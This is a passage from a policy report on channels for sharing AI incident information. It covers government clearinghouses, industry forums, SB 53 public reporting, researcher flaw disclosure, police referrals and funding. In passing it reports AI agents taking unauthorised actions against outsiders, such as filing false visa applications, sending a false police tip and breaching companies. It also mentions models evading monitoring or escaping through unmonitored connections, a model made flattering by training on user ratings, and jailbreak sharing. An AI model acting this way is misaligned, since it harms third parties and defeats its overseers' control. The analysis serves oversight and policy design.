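Apart from the cybersecurity briefings that Anne Neuberger mentioned in 2023, few details are public about what information AI companies have received from the government. Such help can also stop, as CISA's classified sharing with infrastructure companies did in 2024. The companies at the December meeting accepted dates for hiring auditors and setting up internal controls, but CNA did not mention a matching commitment by the government to give them information.

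### Several agencies, several routes

Since January 2025, CISA has had a playbook for companies that want to report AI-related incidents and vulnerabilities voluntarily. According to CISA (2025), it explains how the information is protected and what the agency will do after receiving it. The playbook covers cybersecurity, not every way a model can fail.

Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse that the White House announced in July 2026, works on a larger scale. It collects software flaws that AI models have found, checks them, removes duplicates and sends the results to the people who can repair them. Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight* lists the heads of the Treasury, the Defense Department, Homeland Security, the NSA and CISA among Gold Eagle's members, along with the National Cyber Director. The White House (2026) said the clearinghouse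 had already begun to receive and rank flaws, but gave no numbers.

AI developers can report flaws in other companies' software to Gold Eagle and receive warnings about flaws in their own. Gold Eagle isn't designed to warn them that a rival's model has learned to evade monitoring. Companies thinking of joining face open questions about liability and confidentiality, according to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*. Liability is also a problem for ANCHOR-CI, a new council through which the Department of Homeland Security meets infrastructure companies. Its founding document omits the liability protections of the council it replaced, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*.

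Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit, wants the government to designate AI as critical infrastructure, with CISA as the lead agency. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) explains that the designation would give the industry access to tailored, real-time threat intelligence and help during incidents, often free of charge. Matt Hayden, a former Homeland Security official, told Johnson that choosing a lead agency would start a fight between agencies over jurisdiction.

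CISA helps to run Gold Eagle, but Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, reports that public discussions of the task force have left the agency out. Experts told him that the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA. *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that on 12 November the task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks. These reports would help developers if someone passed them on, because a company may not know that criminals are using its model until a victim complains.

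Governments can also give developers the results of official tests. In May 2026 CAISI was leading a task force called TRAINS, which brought together experts from the NSA and the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, among others, to test models for national security risks, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. A nuclear weapons specialist may recognise a dangerous answer that a company's testers would miss.

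Government test results help a developer more if they include the questions and the model's answers, because engineers can then see what to fix. A score alone shows only that a problem exists. But the questions may be classified if they reveal how a weapon works. Only staff with security clearances could then see them, and a developer with no cleared staff would have to fix the problem without seeing the questions that exposed it.

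### Exchange between national institutes

Governments also share knowledge about AI models with each other. In November 2024, nine countries and the European Union launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which connects public bodies that study and test advanced AI. China was not a founding member. The institutes have tested the same models together to compare methods, which helps show whether different results from two countries reflect a real difference or only different tests.

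This kind of exchange requires sharing few of a developer's trade secrets. Institutes can agree on how many times to repeat a test, what counts as a failure and how to score answers in other languages. Kenyan or Japanese testers may also find failures that people testing only in English would miss.

Sharing the most dangerous results is riskier, because each additional institute gives spies more staff and computers to target. Suppose each institute independently has a 2% chance of a serious leak in a year. The chance of at least one leak that year is about 4% with two institutes and about 18% with ten. The added protection might not justify that increase if most of the ten could only store the information.

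The institutes could also lose access if information leaked. Thurnherr warned that companies may give an institute only what the law requires if they expect their information to be shared widely. British and American officials could still tell other members that a model had failed a test for biological risk without sharing the prompts that succeeded. An institute deciding whether to allow the model in its own country would need more detail, and could ask the developer directly. Even then, another government may obstruct its access, as when American export controls delayed the EU's tests of Anthropic's Mythos.

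### Do closed groups favour the companies inside them?

The Forum's small membership makes candour easier. Its members also accuse Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of copying their models, and they could hardly tell those companies how they detect it. Nvidia's alliance is much more open, but it also vets applicants, and hundreds are waiting. Tech.eu reports that Mark Weatherford, Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy, said members might not want some companies or organisations to take part.

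Developers outside the Forum are still at a disadvantage. A jailbreak that works on several members' models may also work on Mistral's, and Mistral's users would remain exposed after the members had fixed their own models. Microsoft belongs to both the Forum and the alliance, but the Forum restricts what it shares to its own members. Warnings are most useful before release to developers that let anyone download a model's weights, because they cannot fix the copies that people already have.

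The divide is mainly between a few very large companies and everyone else, not simply between closed and open developers, since Meta, OpenAI and Google have all released open-weight models. The Forum used its members' information to develop guidance on dangerous prompts. Customers and regulators can come to judge other developers by such guidance, even though those developers had no part in writing it and might not see the evidence behind it.

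The three leading laboratories could strengthen their position further by setting standards together. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body modelled on the organisation that oversees American brokers, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that they planned to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight. The three companies know more than anyone about which precautions work, but they would also gain from standards that their competitors found expensive to meet.

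The Forum has said that it will try sharing information with non-members, starting with other frontier companies. It could admit any developer whose models passed a published capability threshold and whose security met a published standard, which would make it harder to exclude a competitor for commercial reasons. Small developers below the threshold would still need some warnings. Gold Eagle is a useful precedent because it sends information about a software flaw to those who make or run the affected software, whether or not they are members of a group. When a jailbreak affects a non-member, the Forum could similarly tell them which safeguard failed and how to repair it, while sharing the working prompt only among companies that can store it safely.

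## How do users and affected outsiders report problems, and what are they told?

Most people who see an AI system fail don't belong to an industry forum or know anyone at the company that built it. Developers need to hear from them because automated monitoring misses many incidents. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) cite a study of generative-AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. They add that some harms are spread so widely that neither the developer nor the deployer may detect them unless somebody complains.

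### Ratings, bounties and databases

The easiest way to complain is the thumbs-down button beside a chatbot's answer. A click shows the developer that someone disliked the answer, but not whether it did any harm. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, after training it partly on users' ratings of answers. The model became so flattering that the company began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI said the ratings may have contributed to the flattery, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

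Bug bounties produce more detailed reports, but mostly about security. Almost a year after leading companies promised the White House they would encourage outside reports, few had done so, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Some paid for reports of security flaws, but few strongly encouraged research on safety. Someone who discovers that a medical chatbot gives worse advice to black patients hasn't found a security flaw, so they may not qualify for a bounty.

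Public incident databases accept a wider range of problems. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes two of the best known. When the paper was written, the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents, and the OECD's monitor held 9,218, plus 5,312 hazards, which are events that could plausibly lead to an incident. The OECD uses language models to sort news articles and groups them only within a four-day window, so one event that stays in the news may appear several times.

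Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, but 123 named contributors sent in 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions. Most of these contributors send in articles they have read, so the database largely records what journalists noticed. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examines 1,331 incidents from three public collections that involved children, and every account came from a third party such as a journalist, litigant or regulator, never from a child. Slow harms, such as growing dependence on a chatbot, rarely produce an event that anyone would report. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) adds that technical failures in which nobody dies are less likely to make the news, and that a report can take months to reach a database.

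The yearly totals are therefore hard to interpret. The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The 55% rise could mean that AI systems became more harmful, more people used them, or journalists paid more attention. Editors' choices also affect the totals. At least 15 of the 148 entries added between May and July 2026 concern Kosovo. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) explains that he searched the local press for cases that foreign media had missed, and warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of frequency.

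Mengesha and colleagues show that a few entries can greatly change a count of harmful conversations. They searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. The two matching entries for 2024 covered an estimated two conversations, while the 12 for 2025 covered between 10,014 and 110,025. Of the 2025 entries, six described individual cases, three covered safety tests, and three combined many cases, including one based on a statement by OpenAI about its own users. A single statement from a developer can reveal more about harms in private conversations than a year of news reports.

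### A public reporting system in California

The California Report on Frontier AI Policy (Bommasani et al., June 2025) proposed adverse-event reporting, in which government collects such reports itself, as American health agencies do for suspected vaccine side effects. California included a simpler version in SB 53, which it passed later that year.

| Choice | Proposal in the California Report | SB 53 |
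|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers must, users may | Developers must, members of the public may |
| What is reportable | A tightly defined set of harms at first, with regular reviews to widen it | Four kinds of critical safety incident |
| What the report contains | A standard form, with more documents for more serious events | The date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model |
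| Who sees it | Agencies with authority in the field; possibly other developers, without names | Office of Emergency Services, which may pass it to other officials |

Bommasani and colleagues wanted to start with a narrow definition because overly broad systems in other fields had collected too many trivial reports. But they also valued adverse-event reporting because it can reveal harms that no regulator thought to look for, and users are well placed to notice these. A legislature could do both by keeping the developers' duty narrow and letting the public report any serious harm. SB 53 instead uses the same definition for reports from the public and from developers.

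The office has set up an online portal where both groups can report confidentially, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires the same four items from everyone. Members of the public would struggle with two of them. One is the reason the incident qualifies, which may require showing that a model deceived its developer or that a catastrophic risk materialized. The other is whether the developer was using the model internally, which they can hardly know. Critics told CalMatters (2025) that the law's definition of catastrophic risk also leaves out disinformation and discrimination. A person wrongly accused of benefit fraud by a biased system would therefore have no reason to use the portal.

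It may be hard to find out how much the public uses the reporting mechanism. The yearly report will cover incidents that the office has reviewed, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The office doesn't have to review reports from the public, so the yearly report could omit all of them.

Cost is a reason for caution about anything larger. Bommasani and colleagues argued that adverse-event reporting is relatively cheap, because companies pay only when something goes wrong and officials wait for reports to arrive. They also noted an estimate that administering compulsory cyber-incident reports would cost CISA several billion dollars over ten years, though they thought the benefits would probably be much greater. They would consider exempting developers who tested a model sufficiently before release and published a summary. This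 could weaken the system, because adverse-event reports are most useful for the failures that such tests miss.

### Why users' reports are scarce and weak

Suppose a housing agency's chatbot gives a tenant the wrong deadline for an appeal, and the tenant loses the flat. The model may have invented the date, or the agency may have given it an outdated document. The tenant sees only the answer, so they can't tell which happened. They could complain to the agency, the firm that built the chatbot or the developer of the model, and each could reasonably blame another.

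The tenant also lacks the evidence an investigator would need. Sidhu and colleagues describe a European Commission reporting form that asks for a product's database number, its serial or batch number and its software version. The Commission designed the form for companies, and few members of the public could fill it in. Deployers may not have a full record either, because they can't always monitor everything a user gave the model. Sidhu and colleagues found little research on how to help people with limited technical knowledge report problems.

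A report button would solve part of this problem if it attached the conversation, the time and the model's version, with the user's consent. The deployer could then forward the report to the developer if the fault seemed to lie in the model. The button wouldn't help people who never used the system, such as a job applicant rejected by an employer's software.

Mengesha and colleagues list six conditions that a harm must meet before it appears in a public database. Someone must be able to detect it and must recognise AI as the cause. A record must survive and reach a person willing to report it. The database must then pick up the report, and the event must fit its definition. If 60% of harms passed each stage, a figure chosen only for illustration, about 5% would reach the database. Making one stage perfect would raise this to only about 8%, so a better reporting form can't achieve much alone.

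### Outside researchers and flaw disclosure

Independent researchers can supply the technical detail that most users lack. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Shayne Longpre and 33 co-authors, proposes a system for receiving their reports. It uses "flaw" broadly, to include false answers and racial bias as well as security gaps. At present, researchers either email a developer privately and may never hear back, or shame the company on social media. Longpre said in Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) that neither approach ensures that the flaw gets fixed.

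Under the proposal, a researcher would fill in a standard report with enough detail for the developer to reproduce the flaw and judge its urgency. The researcher would have to avoid harming users, protect their privacy and disclose the flaw responsibly. Companies would promise not to sue or ban researchers who followed these rules. A Disclosure Coordination Center would pass the report to other developers whose models might have the same flaw. The public could see which flaws were known and what developers had done about them.

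The centre is the most ambitious part and probably the most useful, because the same flaw can require action by several organisations. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of a model that readily generates images of child sexual abuse. The organisations that supplied its training data should check that data for real images of abuse, and companies that build on the model should check their own products. But a public list of unrepaired flaws would help attackers, so Bommasani and colleagues recommend warning those who can repair a specific vulnerability before releasing the details more widely. In April 2025 Longpre's team was planning a prototype website for reports and discussing a trial of the centre with partners.

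Many companies' terms of service prohibit the kind of testing that reveals safety problems, so outside researchers who do it risk losing their accounts or facing legal action. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* cites an earlier study of seven leading developers, which found that none offered comprehensive protection for outside research. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a safe harbour. This would protect researchers who find flaws, unlike the safe harbours for developers that report their own incidents.

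People who look for ordinary security flaws already have some protection. In 2022 the US Department of Justice said it would no longer prosecute good-faith security research under the main federal law against hacking, according to CyberScoop. It is less clear that this policy covers people who test whether a chatbot encourages self-harm, since they aren't looking for a way to break in.

In January 2026 HackerOne (2026), a company that runs bug bounty programmes, published a standard promise for AI research. A company that adopts it agrees not to take legal action against good-faith testers, to give them limited exemptions from its terms of service, and to support them if someone else makes a claim against them. The promise covers only systems that the company owns or controls, according to Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing*. A researcher with a shop's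 permission to test its chatbot could therefore still lose access to the underlying model if another company controls it.

Developers object that an attacker can claim to be a researcher. Clear rules of conduct largely answer this objection, because someone who steals data or sells a jailbreak has broken them. Telling attackers from researchers is harder while testing is still under way, so a company could suspend a suspicious account and let its owner appeal to a human reviewer.

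### What developers tell users

System cards are the main public account of how a developer tested a model. SB 53 requires developers to publish a new model's intended uses and restrictions, and a way to contact the company. The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to describe the models' capabilities and limitations to firms that build on them.

These documents are often incomplete and hard to compare. The AI Index found that almost all leading frontier developers publish results on capability tests, but that results on responsible-AI tests, such as those for safety and fairness, remain sparse. A customer can therefore easily compare two models' general abilities but may find no safety test with published results for both. A developer that hasn't published a result may still have run a private test.

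Developers' average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which measures what they disclose, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, according to Particle's *Stanford’s 2026 AI Index Finds Adoption Surging* (2026). Part of the fall may come from the 2025 edition's different criteria and added companies, but 40 is still a poor score for an industry that has promised openness since 2023.

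A system card describes a model at its release, but developers keep changing models afterwards. OpenAI did not announce the flattering GPT-4o update in advance because it expected users to notice little difference, but it later promised to announce even subtle changes. Such notices matter most to deployers. If a hospital tests a chatbot in March and the developer changes the model in April, the hospital's results may no longer apply. The hospital needs to know which version changed and which faults remain, and it may need to keep using the old version while it repeats its tests.

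### Notice to organisations that an agent has entered

People who have never used a model may need a warning about it too. A Mitiga executive argues in TechRadar that the federal guidance of October 2026 was written for laboratories, although many of the organisations that agents affected were not training or testing an agent.

The figures he uses to support this need some care. He counts roughly 30 unauthorised actions that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October, puts the likely total at over 80, and estimates that about half reached an outside party. The article doesn't list the cases, and the total depends on how they are counted. Anthropic's 20 false visa applications, for instance, could count as one incident or 20. He says Anthropic took 72 days to discover the false police tip, which matches the company's own dates. He puts the gap between Google's breach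 of three companies and Google's confirmation of it at roughly four months, but Soares put it at nearly two. His argument doesn't depend much on the exact totals, because the confirmed cases already show that agents reached outsiders who heard about it late.

The guidance does more for victims than his criticism suggests, since it asks developers to notify victims, as he acknowledges in his recommendations. But the request is voluntary, and the guidance gives victims little advice on what to do next. NIST plans to cover agents in ordinary use later.

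Victims who are notified late may also have lost their evidence, because organisations typically delete their logs after 90 days, according to the executive. By his count, Australia heard about the breach of its Medicare portal after 84 days, which would leave an organisation with that policy six days to save its records. He advises keeping logs longer and writing notification terms into contracts with AI vendors. Those terms would help a vendor's customers, but not outsiders such as the Philadelphia police, who had no contract with the company whose model sent them a false tip. Outsiders would need a law that requires developers to notify those affected, sets a deadline and lists what the notice must contain.

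### When developers tell the police about users

Developers also hold information about their users, some of whom may be planning violence. Atherton lists five cases in which someone reportedly or allegedly used ChatGPT in connection with an attack or killing, including a mass shooting at Florida State University and the stabbing of three pupils at a Finnish school. These accounts rest largely on allegations and don't show that a warning would have prevented any of the violence.

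In June 2025 OpenAI's abuse-detection systems identified a Canadian user whose messages involved violence, and the company banned the account. It considered telling the police but decided that the messages didn't show an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, which was its threshold for a referral. In February 2026 the user carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI then contacted the police, and later told the Canadian government that it had changed its rules and would now refer such an account.

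In August 2025, OpenAI described how it handles conversations in which someone seems to be planning to hurt others. Software flags the conversations, and a small team reviews them. The reviewers can ban the user and, if they see an imminent threat, refer the case to the police. The company said at the time that it didn't refer cases of self-harm, to respect users' privacy.

American law allows a provider of communication services to give police a user's messages without a warrant if the provider believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury requires it. Congress wrote that law in 1986 for services such as email, so whether it covers chatbots is open to argument. The law doesn't require disclosure, which leaves much of the decision to each company.

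The privacy objection to referring users to the police is that people tell chatbots things they would tell few people, and a mistaken referral could bring armed police to an innocent person's door. Suppose 100 of a service's 100 million users are planning an attack. Software flags 90 of them, but also flags one in every 10,000 other users, or about 10,000 innocent people. Fewer than 1% of the flagged users are therefore dangerous. If human reviewers then dismiss 99% of the innocent users and keep 81 of the 90 dangerous ones, the police receive 181 names, about 100 of which belong to innocent people. With a looser threshold, reviewers might keep 88 of the dangerous users but dismiss only 95% of the innocent ones. The police would then receive the names of seven more attackers and about 400 more innocent people.

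Civil libertarians also worry about free speech. A novelist researching a murder or a student reading extremist propaganda may stop asking questions if those questions could be reported to the police. Companies can reply that they refer only threats of imminent violence, after a person has read the conversation, and that therapists must sometimes do the same. This reply is fairly strong for a specific plan to attack a named school, but weaker for vague or angry messages, because a reviewer sees only text and knows much less about the writer than a therapist would.

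If a government ordered companies to search every conversation for signs of crime, the constitutional objection would be stronger, because the companies would be searching on the state's behalf without a warrant. A voluntary system with narrow criteria for referral avoids much of this problem, but users still have to trust reviewers they can't see. Companies could publish how many users they refer and how many referrals the police consider justified, and tell people afterwards when a referral proved mistaken. Reports about a model's failures raise fewer of these problems, because a developer can usually describe a jailbreak to officials without naming the person who found it.

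## Who pays for the channels, and how can policy bring them into being?

Reports from developers, users and researchers are useful only if someone pays for the systems that carry them and the people who read them. In the CSET study, Narayanan and colleagues advised policymakers to fund research and development of information-sharing channels, and to write effective ways of sharing into present and future policies. All five proposals in the study need information sharing, so this would make each of them easier to carry out. A legislature could therefore start funding channels before it chose between licences, audits and liability.

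### Can a channel come before its purpose?

The Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 brief advises designers to define a channel's objectives at the outset and to identify who needs which information. If the mandate is vague, recipients may be overwhelmed by reports that are irrelevant to their decisions, and no one may act on an urgent warning because nobody is responsible for receiving it.

This objection applies to some parts of a channel more than others. A licensing office needs test results before a model's release, a court needs records years after an accident, and an emergency team needs a phone call within hours. But all three need to know which model was involved, when the event happened and whether anyone has altered the record. Money spent on the parts of a channel that provide this shared information is useful whichever proposal is adopted, while a complete reporting office might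 turn out to be designed for the wrong decision.

California's emergency telephone system shows how expensive an early design choice can be. The state's Office of Emergency Services, which also receives AI incident reports under SB 53, has been moving 911 calls to an internet-based network. According to the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026), the office expected to finish by 2022, at a cost of $132 million over five years and $40 million in ongoing costs. By March 2026 the state had spent $456.6 million, and the completion date had slipped to 2030. The office had divided the state into four regions, each with its own contract. After the first 23 dispatch centres had problems, including reports of lost and misrouted calls, it decided the regional design was not viable.

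Everyone involved knew what a 911 call was for, but designers of an AI channel know less about the decisions it will inform. They therefore have even more reason to try a small version first.

A channel that helps every proposal may still not be the best use of the money. Narayanan and colleagues acknowledge that government resources are limited and that pursuing one priority leaves less for others. The federal testing centre, for instance, might have to pay incident analysts from the same small budget that funds its tests.

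### What the recipients have to spend

That centre, CAISI, received $10 million in fiscal year 2026, as it had in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Congress told NIST, the centre's parent body, to spend at least $55 million on AI research and "up to" $10 million on the centre, Federal Budget IQ reports. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the centre's funding for the year at about $15 million, because it also counts half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund.

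The British AI Security Institute has far more funding than the American centre. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White* (2026) puts the American centre's $10 million at about one-eighth of the British budget, while Transformer reports that the British institute has almost six times the American funding and more than three times the staff. The two comparisons are consistent if the British budget is between $80 million and $90 million.

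| Recipient | Yearly budget | What the money covers |
|---|---|---|
| CAISSI (United States) | $10 million, or about $15 million with the loan | Model tests, standards and agreements with developers, as well as any work on incident reports |
| AI Security Institute (Britain) | Roughly $80–90 million, inferred from the two comparisons | Model tests, research and advice to other parts of government |
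| Office of Emergency Services (California) | $3 billion and 1,914 positions, proposed for 2026–27 | All the state's emergency work, including $2.4 billion for a division that handles grants and disaster funding |
| New York's new AI office | Its operating costs, charged to large developers | Administration of the RAISE Act |

California's total therefore says little about how many AI reports the office could handle.

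More money seems to have brought Britain better results. Transformer notes that the system cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by the American centre. This is weak evidence, since developers choose what to include and the American centre may have reported classified findings privately. The centre also stopped publishing its model assessments in June 2026, which makes its work harder to judge.

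Besides its funding problems, the centre has no permanent leader. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Some people hope that this will bring the centre more prominence and funding, while critics fear that officials will alter or tone down its findings to suit the technology industry. The arrangement may also make a developer in a dispute with the administration hesitate to send the centre a candid account of a failure.

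A bill from Representative Obernolte would give the centre a permanent basis in law and authorise a larger budget of $20 million a year. The House science committee approved it unanimously in June 2026. Obernolte thinks the centre will eventually need closer to $100 million. FedScoop reports that he proposed that figure in committee and withdrew it because nobody could yet know the exact need. Transformer's sources say instead that a House rule prevented the committee from going above $20 million. Even if the bill passes, Congress must still provide the money in a separate spending law.

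### How many analysts a channel needs

Invented numbers can give an idea of what these budgets could support. Suppose an office receives 200 incident reports a year and spends 40 hours on each, and also receives 2,000 near-miss reports and spends two hours on each. That takes 8,000 + 4,000 = 12,000 hours. If an analyst works 1,600 hours a year, the office needs 7.5 analysts. With ten times as many near-miss reports, it needs 30.

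The table adds an assumed cost of $250,000 per analyst, including equipment, office space and security checks. In the last row, the analysts read only the most serious tenth of the near misses in full and spend six minutes on each of the others.

| Reports received in a year | Hours | Analysts | Cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 200 incidents and 2,000 near misses | 12,000 | 7.5 | $1.9 million |
| 200 incidents and 20,000 near misses | 48,000 | 30 | $7.5 million |
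| The same, with quick sorting of near misses | 13,800 | 8.6 | $2.2 million |

Thirty analysts would use up three-quarters of CAISSI's regular budget. If the office sorted near-miss reports quickly, it could accept ten times as many with only about one more analyst, so how it sorts them affects its budget more than how many it accepts.

Yearly averages also hide busy periods. Together, the 7.5 analysts work 1,000 hours a month. If a quarter of the year's incidents came in a single month, that month's reports would take about 2,330 hours, and the last report might wait more than two months. An office could prepare for this by arranging to borrow specialists from other agencies.

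Night cover is expensive too. Keeping one person on duty at all times takes 8,760 hours a year, or the work of about 5.5 analysts. They could read reports of near misses on quiet nights, but few of them would be on duty at once. The Forum advises institutions to build on the staff and procedures they already have for other kinds of incident. An existing emergency office could take urgent calls at night and wake an AI specialist when necessary.

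### Who should pay

Taxpayers fund CAISSI and the American aviation reporting system, so neither relies on money from the companies that report to it. But public budgets do not necessarily grow with the workload. CAISSI's regular funding stayed at $10 million for three years while models became much more capable, and the aviation system's funding also stayed flat for years.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* will require large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to share the full cost of administering the law. With few exceptions, they may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless they have paid their share and filed a current disclosure statement. The Act's new office is part of the New York Department of Financial Services, which already funds itself entirely through charges on the firms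 it regulates.

The charge need not burden developers. If eight of them split the $7.5 million for 30 analysts equally, each would pay about $940,000, less than 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company covered.

A regulator funded by such levies may go easy on the firms that pay them. The department spreads its existing charges over more than 3,000 financial institutions, so it depends little on any one of them, but there are only a few large frontier developers. Making the levy compulsory reduces the risk, because a company can't withhold payment when it dislikes a decision. The state should also avoid charging per report, because that would penalise developers for reporting.

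California funds its 911 system with another kind of levy. The state divides the spending it has authorised by the number of telephone lines and charges each line the result, currently 41 cents a month. Income can therefore rise with costs until the charge reaches its limit of 80 cents. But a reliable income may also keep an expensive project going for longer than it should. The state's Legislative Analyst's Office complained that the 911 project lacked close oversight, and recommended a pause until the emergency office could explain what had gone wrong and how other designs compared.

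Membership fees suit a closed group such as the Frontier Model Forum, whose members benefit directly from the information they receive. They work less well when the members who most need warnings have the least money. The Multi-State ISAC, the American states' cybersecurity centre, faced this problem when its federal funding agreement ended on 30 September 2025 and it turned to paid membership. A small town with no security staff will probably find the fee harder to afford than a large state will, and an attacker who gets into the town's systems may then reach the state's.

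Philanthropists can pay for an early version before a legislature decides whether to act. But grants usually last only a few years, and a small number of donors may come to influence the debate as well as the project. Coefficient Giving, for example, is the main funder of Transformer and now employs two contributors to Carnegie's report on SB 53.

A levy looks like the best way to fund a compulsory channel, because it makes the companies that create the work pay for it. Taxes or philanthropy are better for research whose results everyone can use, since each company would otherwise be tempted to wait for a competitor to fund it.

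### What research money could buy

The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked an open collection of trusted guidance and tools first for cost-effectiveness, incident response frameworks third, and information sharing sixth. Only a little over 20 people contributed, but the order makes practical sense because shared guidance costs little and also helps organisations that never join a channel.

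A common report format should cover more than security breaches, because a technically secure system can still give dangerous advice. MeriTalk reports that NIST is considering splitting its revised guidance into one part on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and another on misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions. Researchers could test a draft form by giving the same 50 cases to analysts at several organisations. If half called a case a near miss and the rest called it an incident, NIST would know which definition to rewrite.

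Reliable attribution needs identification that outsiders can't forge. A developer's network equipment could sign each of an agent's requests with a secret key, and a website could check the signature against a public list but couldn't produce a signature itself. To protect users' privacy, the signature could carry a random number that only the developer could match to a customer. But an agent that escaped through an unmonitored connection would leave no signature, so research would also have to cover unsigned traffic. NIST plans separate work on common methods for tracing what AI systems do.

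A system could make its log tamper-resistant by including in each new entry a cryptographic fingerprint of the previous one. Anyone who changed an old entry would then have to recalculate every later fingerprint to hide the change. If the developer also sent the latest fingerprint to an outside body every day, it couldn't rewrite earlier days' entries without being caught. This protects only what the system recorded, so research could look for ways to detect missing actions, for instance by comparing an agent's log with the records of the websites it visited.

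Some methods let developers share a total without revealing their own figures. Suppose developers A, B and C had 3, 5 and 12 near misses. A and B secretly agree on the random number 40, A and C on 15, and B and C on 60. In each pair, one developer adds the number to its report and the other subtracts it, so the random numbers cancel out when the reports are added together.

- A reports 3 + 40 + 15 = 58.
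- B reports 5 − 40 + 60 = 25.
- C reports 12 − 15 − 60 = −63.

The random numbers cancel out, so the three reports add up to 20, the true total. The authority learns nothing else unless a developer reveals its secret numbers. But the authority can't tell whether C lied about its 12 near misses, or learn from the total what went wrong, so such methods suit statistics better than warnings.

Gekker and colleagues' experts also gave high priority to confidential computing, in which special hardware protects data even while a computer is using it. They recommended it for protecting models and code, but developers might also use it to check whether they had seen the same jailbreak without revealing the rest of their collections.

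NIST would be well suited to much of this work. It plans one group to exchange lessons on AI incidents and another to discuss how to monitor and contain highly capable agents. With a budget for exercises, these groups could have several companies respond to a simulated escape by an AI agent and find out where reports were held up.

### Ways to bring a channel into being

A legal mandate can make companies share information they would never volunteer, but only if violations have consequences. Under New York's act, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, but private citizens can't sue. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the first fine would be at most 0.2% of that revenue. Other provisions of the act may matter more. For example, every large developer must name three contacts to answer inquiries from government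 bodies, so officials investigating an agent will know whom to call.

Governments could also require incident reports in their contracts. A purchasing agency might get better information this way than through a general law, because it could specify the logs it wanted for each product. But the requirement would bind only companies that sell to the government, and an agency that badly needed a model might waive it. A government can also use its buying power in disputes unrelated to incident reporting, as the Pentagon did when it labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk.

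Neither approach solves the problem of several governments asking for the same facts. The RAISE Act partly solves it. Like California, New York may accept reports made under comparable federal rules, but the developer must send the state a copy at the same time. The developer then writes one report, and New York doesn't have to wait for a federal official to forward it.

Several governments could go further and set up a single website that sends each report to every office entitled to it. California's 911 project shows the drawbacks of both divided and centralized systems. With four suppliers, the office found faults hard to resolve, but the committee's staff warn that a statewide system could fail everywhere at once, as Pennsylvania's did in July 2025. A single form with a backup way to deliver it would avoid most of the duplication without making every report depend on one website.

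A safe harbour pilot would need a better measure of success than the number of reports, which could also rise because more had gone wrong. Evaluators could examine a sample of test logs before and during the pilot, and calculate what share of the failures they found had already been reported by the developer. If that share rose from 30% to 60%, the government would have good evidence that developers had become more open, although they might report more only because they knew about the checks.

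Review dates address what Ziosi and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may entrench bad rules but waiting leaves society exposed to serious risks. New York's yearly report on incidents must therefore include any changes to the law that the office recommends. The office can also write regulations itself, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* explains, so some changes won't have to wait for the legislature. A review date is safer than an expiry date because the channel keeps working if legislators can't agree after a review. The federal protections for sharing cyber threat data, by contrast, lapsed twice when Congress failed to renew them in time.

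### Voluntary and compulsory channels together

The Forum warns that companies will limit what they share if joining a voluntary group can expose them to reporting duties. Legislators can largely prevent this by tying the duty to the incident rather than to what a company tells the group. A developer whose model had caused a reportable incident would have to report it whether or not it had told the Forum, and telling the Forum about a harmless weakness would create no duty.

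A warning could still create work for the company that receives it. If a rival's warning led a developer to search its logs and find a critical safety incident, the developer would have 72 hours to report it under New York law. Some companies might prefer not to hear the warning, but a law that excused them would reward companies for staying uninformed.

At present this will rarely happen, because New York's definition requires serious harm or a dangerous form of deception. The Forum's concern will matter more if legislators extend mandatory reporting to near misses, since an ordinary exchange about a weakness could then reveal dozens of reportable events. Monthly summaries of near misses would limit this problem by letting developers exchange jailbreaks and fixes without sending the authority every message.

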